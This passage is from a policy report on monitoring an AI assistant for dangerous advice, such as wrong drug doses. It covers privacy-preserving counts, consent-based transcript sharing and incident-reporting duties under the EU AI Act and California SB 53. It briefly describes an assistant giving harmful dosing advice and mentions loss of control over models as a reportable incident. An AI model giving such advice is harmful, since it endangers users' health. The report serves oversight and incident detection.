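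Advance consent helps people who are unaware of the failure, but only if the detector flags it. If the user doesn't notice that a dose is wrong and the detector doesn't flag it, the conversation will not reach the developer under any form of consent.

A transcript may also expose people who never agreed to share their information. A woman who asks about her mother's blood thinner can consent to sharing her own words, but those words reveal her mother's illness. Masking names offers limited protection, as the experiments with interview transcripts showed. The device could send only the question and the answer that triggered the flag. It could also write a fictional question about the same drug and dose, and check whether the assistant makes the same mistake. If the mistake recurs, engineers can study the fictional version, and the original never has to leave the device. If not, the cause may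 lie in a detail that the rewriting removed, and the device would have to ask the user to share the real conversation.

The request to share a conversation may come when the user is ill or frightened, and the developer benefits if the user agrees. Consent means little if a user has to share the conversation to receive a warning, a refund or continued access to the assistant. An employer that manages its staff's phones might turn on sharing for all of them. At a minimum, the device should warn a user about dangerous advice whether or not she shares the conversation, and the developer should not learn who refused. Paying users to share is harder to judge. It could make a panel more representative by bringing in people who would otherwise stay away, but it puts the most pressure on those who need the money.

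### Asking after an alarm

In a two-stage design, transcripts are requested only when the private count shows a problem. Dai and colleagues mention a similar possibility, in which the administrator collects more data after seeing a pattern in the reports. For the assistant, the two-stage design could work as follows.

1. Every device takes part in the weekly private count. If its detector flags a conversation, the device keeps a copy for four weeks but does not send it.
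2. When the count passes the alarm threshold, the developer sends the same request to all 10 million devices, naming the kind of failure.
3. A device with a matching flag warns its owner, shows her the conversation and asks whether she will share it. The other devices do nothing.
4. If she agrees, the device encrypts the conversation and sends it. If she refuses, it sends nothing.

The request depends only on the noisy count, so it uses no additional privacy budget. Because every device receives it, the developer does not learn which owners saw a question or which of them refused. The reply is the weak point, because someone watching the network could notice that a phone uploaded something soon after the request and conclude that the assistant had failed on it. Sending the conversation through a relay after a random delay would make this harder. Anyone else who can unlock the phone, such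 as a controlling partner, can also see the stored copy and the message on the screen.

People may be more willing to share one conversation they have just seen than to agree in advance to share any flagged conversation. If 20% agreed, eight failures would have an 83% chance of producing at least one transcript, compared with 15% if 2% had agreed in advance. The 20% is an assumption, and a developer would have to measure the real figure. An attacker with a few phones could still cause a false alarm, but engineers would then have conversations they could try to reproduce.

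With a perfect detector and ε = 1, this design would almost always start the search for a cause in the example week. With the detector described earlier, the 90 real flags would push the total past the alarm threshold in only about 2% of such weeks, so the search would rarely start. If the alarm did go off, about 10,000 people would receive a warning, and more than 99% of the warnings would be wrong. If 20% of those people agreed to share their conversations, reviewers would receive about 2,000, of which 18 would contain a real failure. A panel would be more useful here, because its reviewers can find real failures without waiting for the total to rise.

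The two-stage design also can't be used to investigate a single case, because the device asks its owner to share a conversation only after an alarm. For the short list of failures that deserve an investigation after the first case, the device should ask immediately. At a specificity of 99.9%, this would produce about 10,000 mistaken requests a week, and people would soon learn to dismiss them. A detector for one narrow category, such as lethal doses of common drugs, might reach 99.999%, reducing the number to about 100 a week. The private count would still help the developer estimate how many cases people had not shared, for example if it showed about 100 cases but only two people had shared a conversation.

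### What the law requires after one incident

For some failures, the law already requires a report after the first case. Article 73 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to report "any serious incident" to the authorities of the country where it happened, according to the text on the European Commission's AI Act website. A death or serious harm to one person's health qualifies. The provider must report as soon as it establishes that its system caused the incident or is reasonably likely to have caused it, and at most 15 days after learning of the incident. The limit is 10 days for a death, and two days for a widespread infringement or a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, according to The Art of Service's *EU AI Act EUAI-Art.73*.

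The start date of this duty is less clear. Future of Life Institute's *Article 73* gives it as 2 August 2026. The EU amended the Act in July 2026, but the law firm Steptoe notes that the amendments only change the start dates they specifically address. They postponed the rules that determine which systems are high-risk. According to the official text in Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), those rules apply from 2 December 2027 to the sensitive uses listed in the Act, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that EU safety law already covers. The most natural reading is therefore that Article 73 has formally started but will have little or no practical effect before December 2027. Most systems already on the market by the relevant date will stay exempt until their design changes significantly.

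The assistant in the example might never fall under Article 73, since a general assistant is not high-risk merely because people ask it about medicines. It could be high-risk if the developer sold it as a medical device. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that, under the amended Act, incident reports for many high-risk systems that run on their developer's own general-purpose model go to the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator. AI in products covered by EU safety law is an exception.

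Article 55 of the Act is more likely to matter to a large developer today. It requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models, which the Act classes as posing systemic risk, to report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay. This duty too can apply to a single incident, and it has been in force since August 2025. Steptoe confirms that the amendments did not suspend the obligations for general-purpose models.

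California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, also applies to single incidents, but to very different ones. As enacted, it gives developers of the largest models 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and 24 hours to alert an authority if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. These incidents include injuries caused by the theft of a model or loss of control over one, and harm from a catastrophic risk, for which the law sets a threshold of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. A wrong dose that killed one user would almost certainly not qualify.

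A developer cannot meet any of these duties by forwarding a noisy total, because a regulator needs to know what happened. FLARE-AI does not meet them either, since Longpre and colleagues designed it to coordinate reports between organisations, not to satisfy legal requirements. The deadlines in Article 73 and SB 53 depend on when the developer learns of an incident, so a developer that collected only private counts might never have to report the individual cases included in them. It is unclear whether an alarm showing about 100 failures would start the 15-day deadline under Article 73 if the developer could not identify any of them.

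The Commission described early detection of risks as one purpose of Article 73 when it published draft guidance in September 2025 (European Commission's *AI Act* (2025)). A developer that chose its privacy settings to avoid learning about deaths would defeat that purpose. The Act also requires providers of high-risk systems to monitor them after release, and the Commission has until 2 September 2027 to issue guidance on their monitoring plans. The Commission could use that guidance to clarify whether a private count is enough, or whether providers must also give users a way to report what happened to them.
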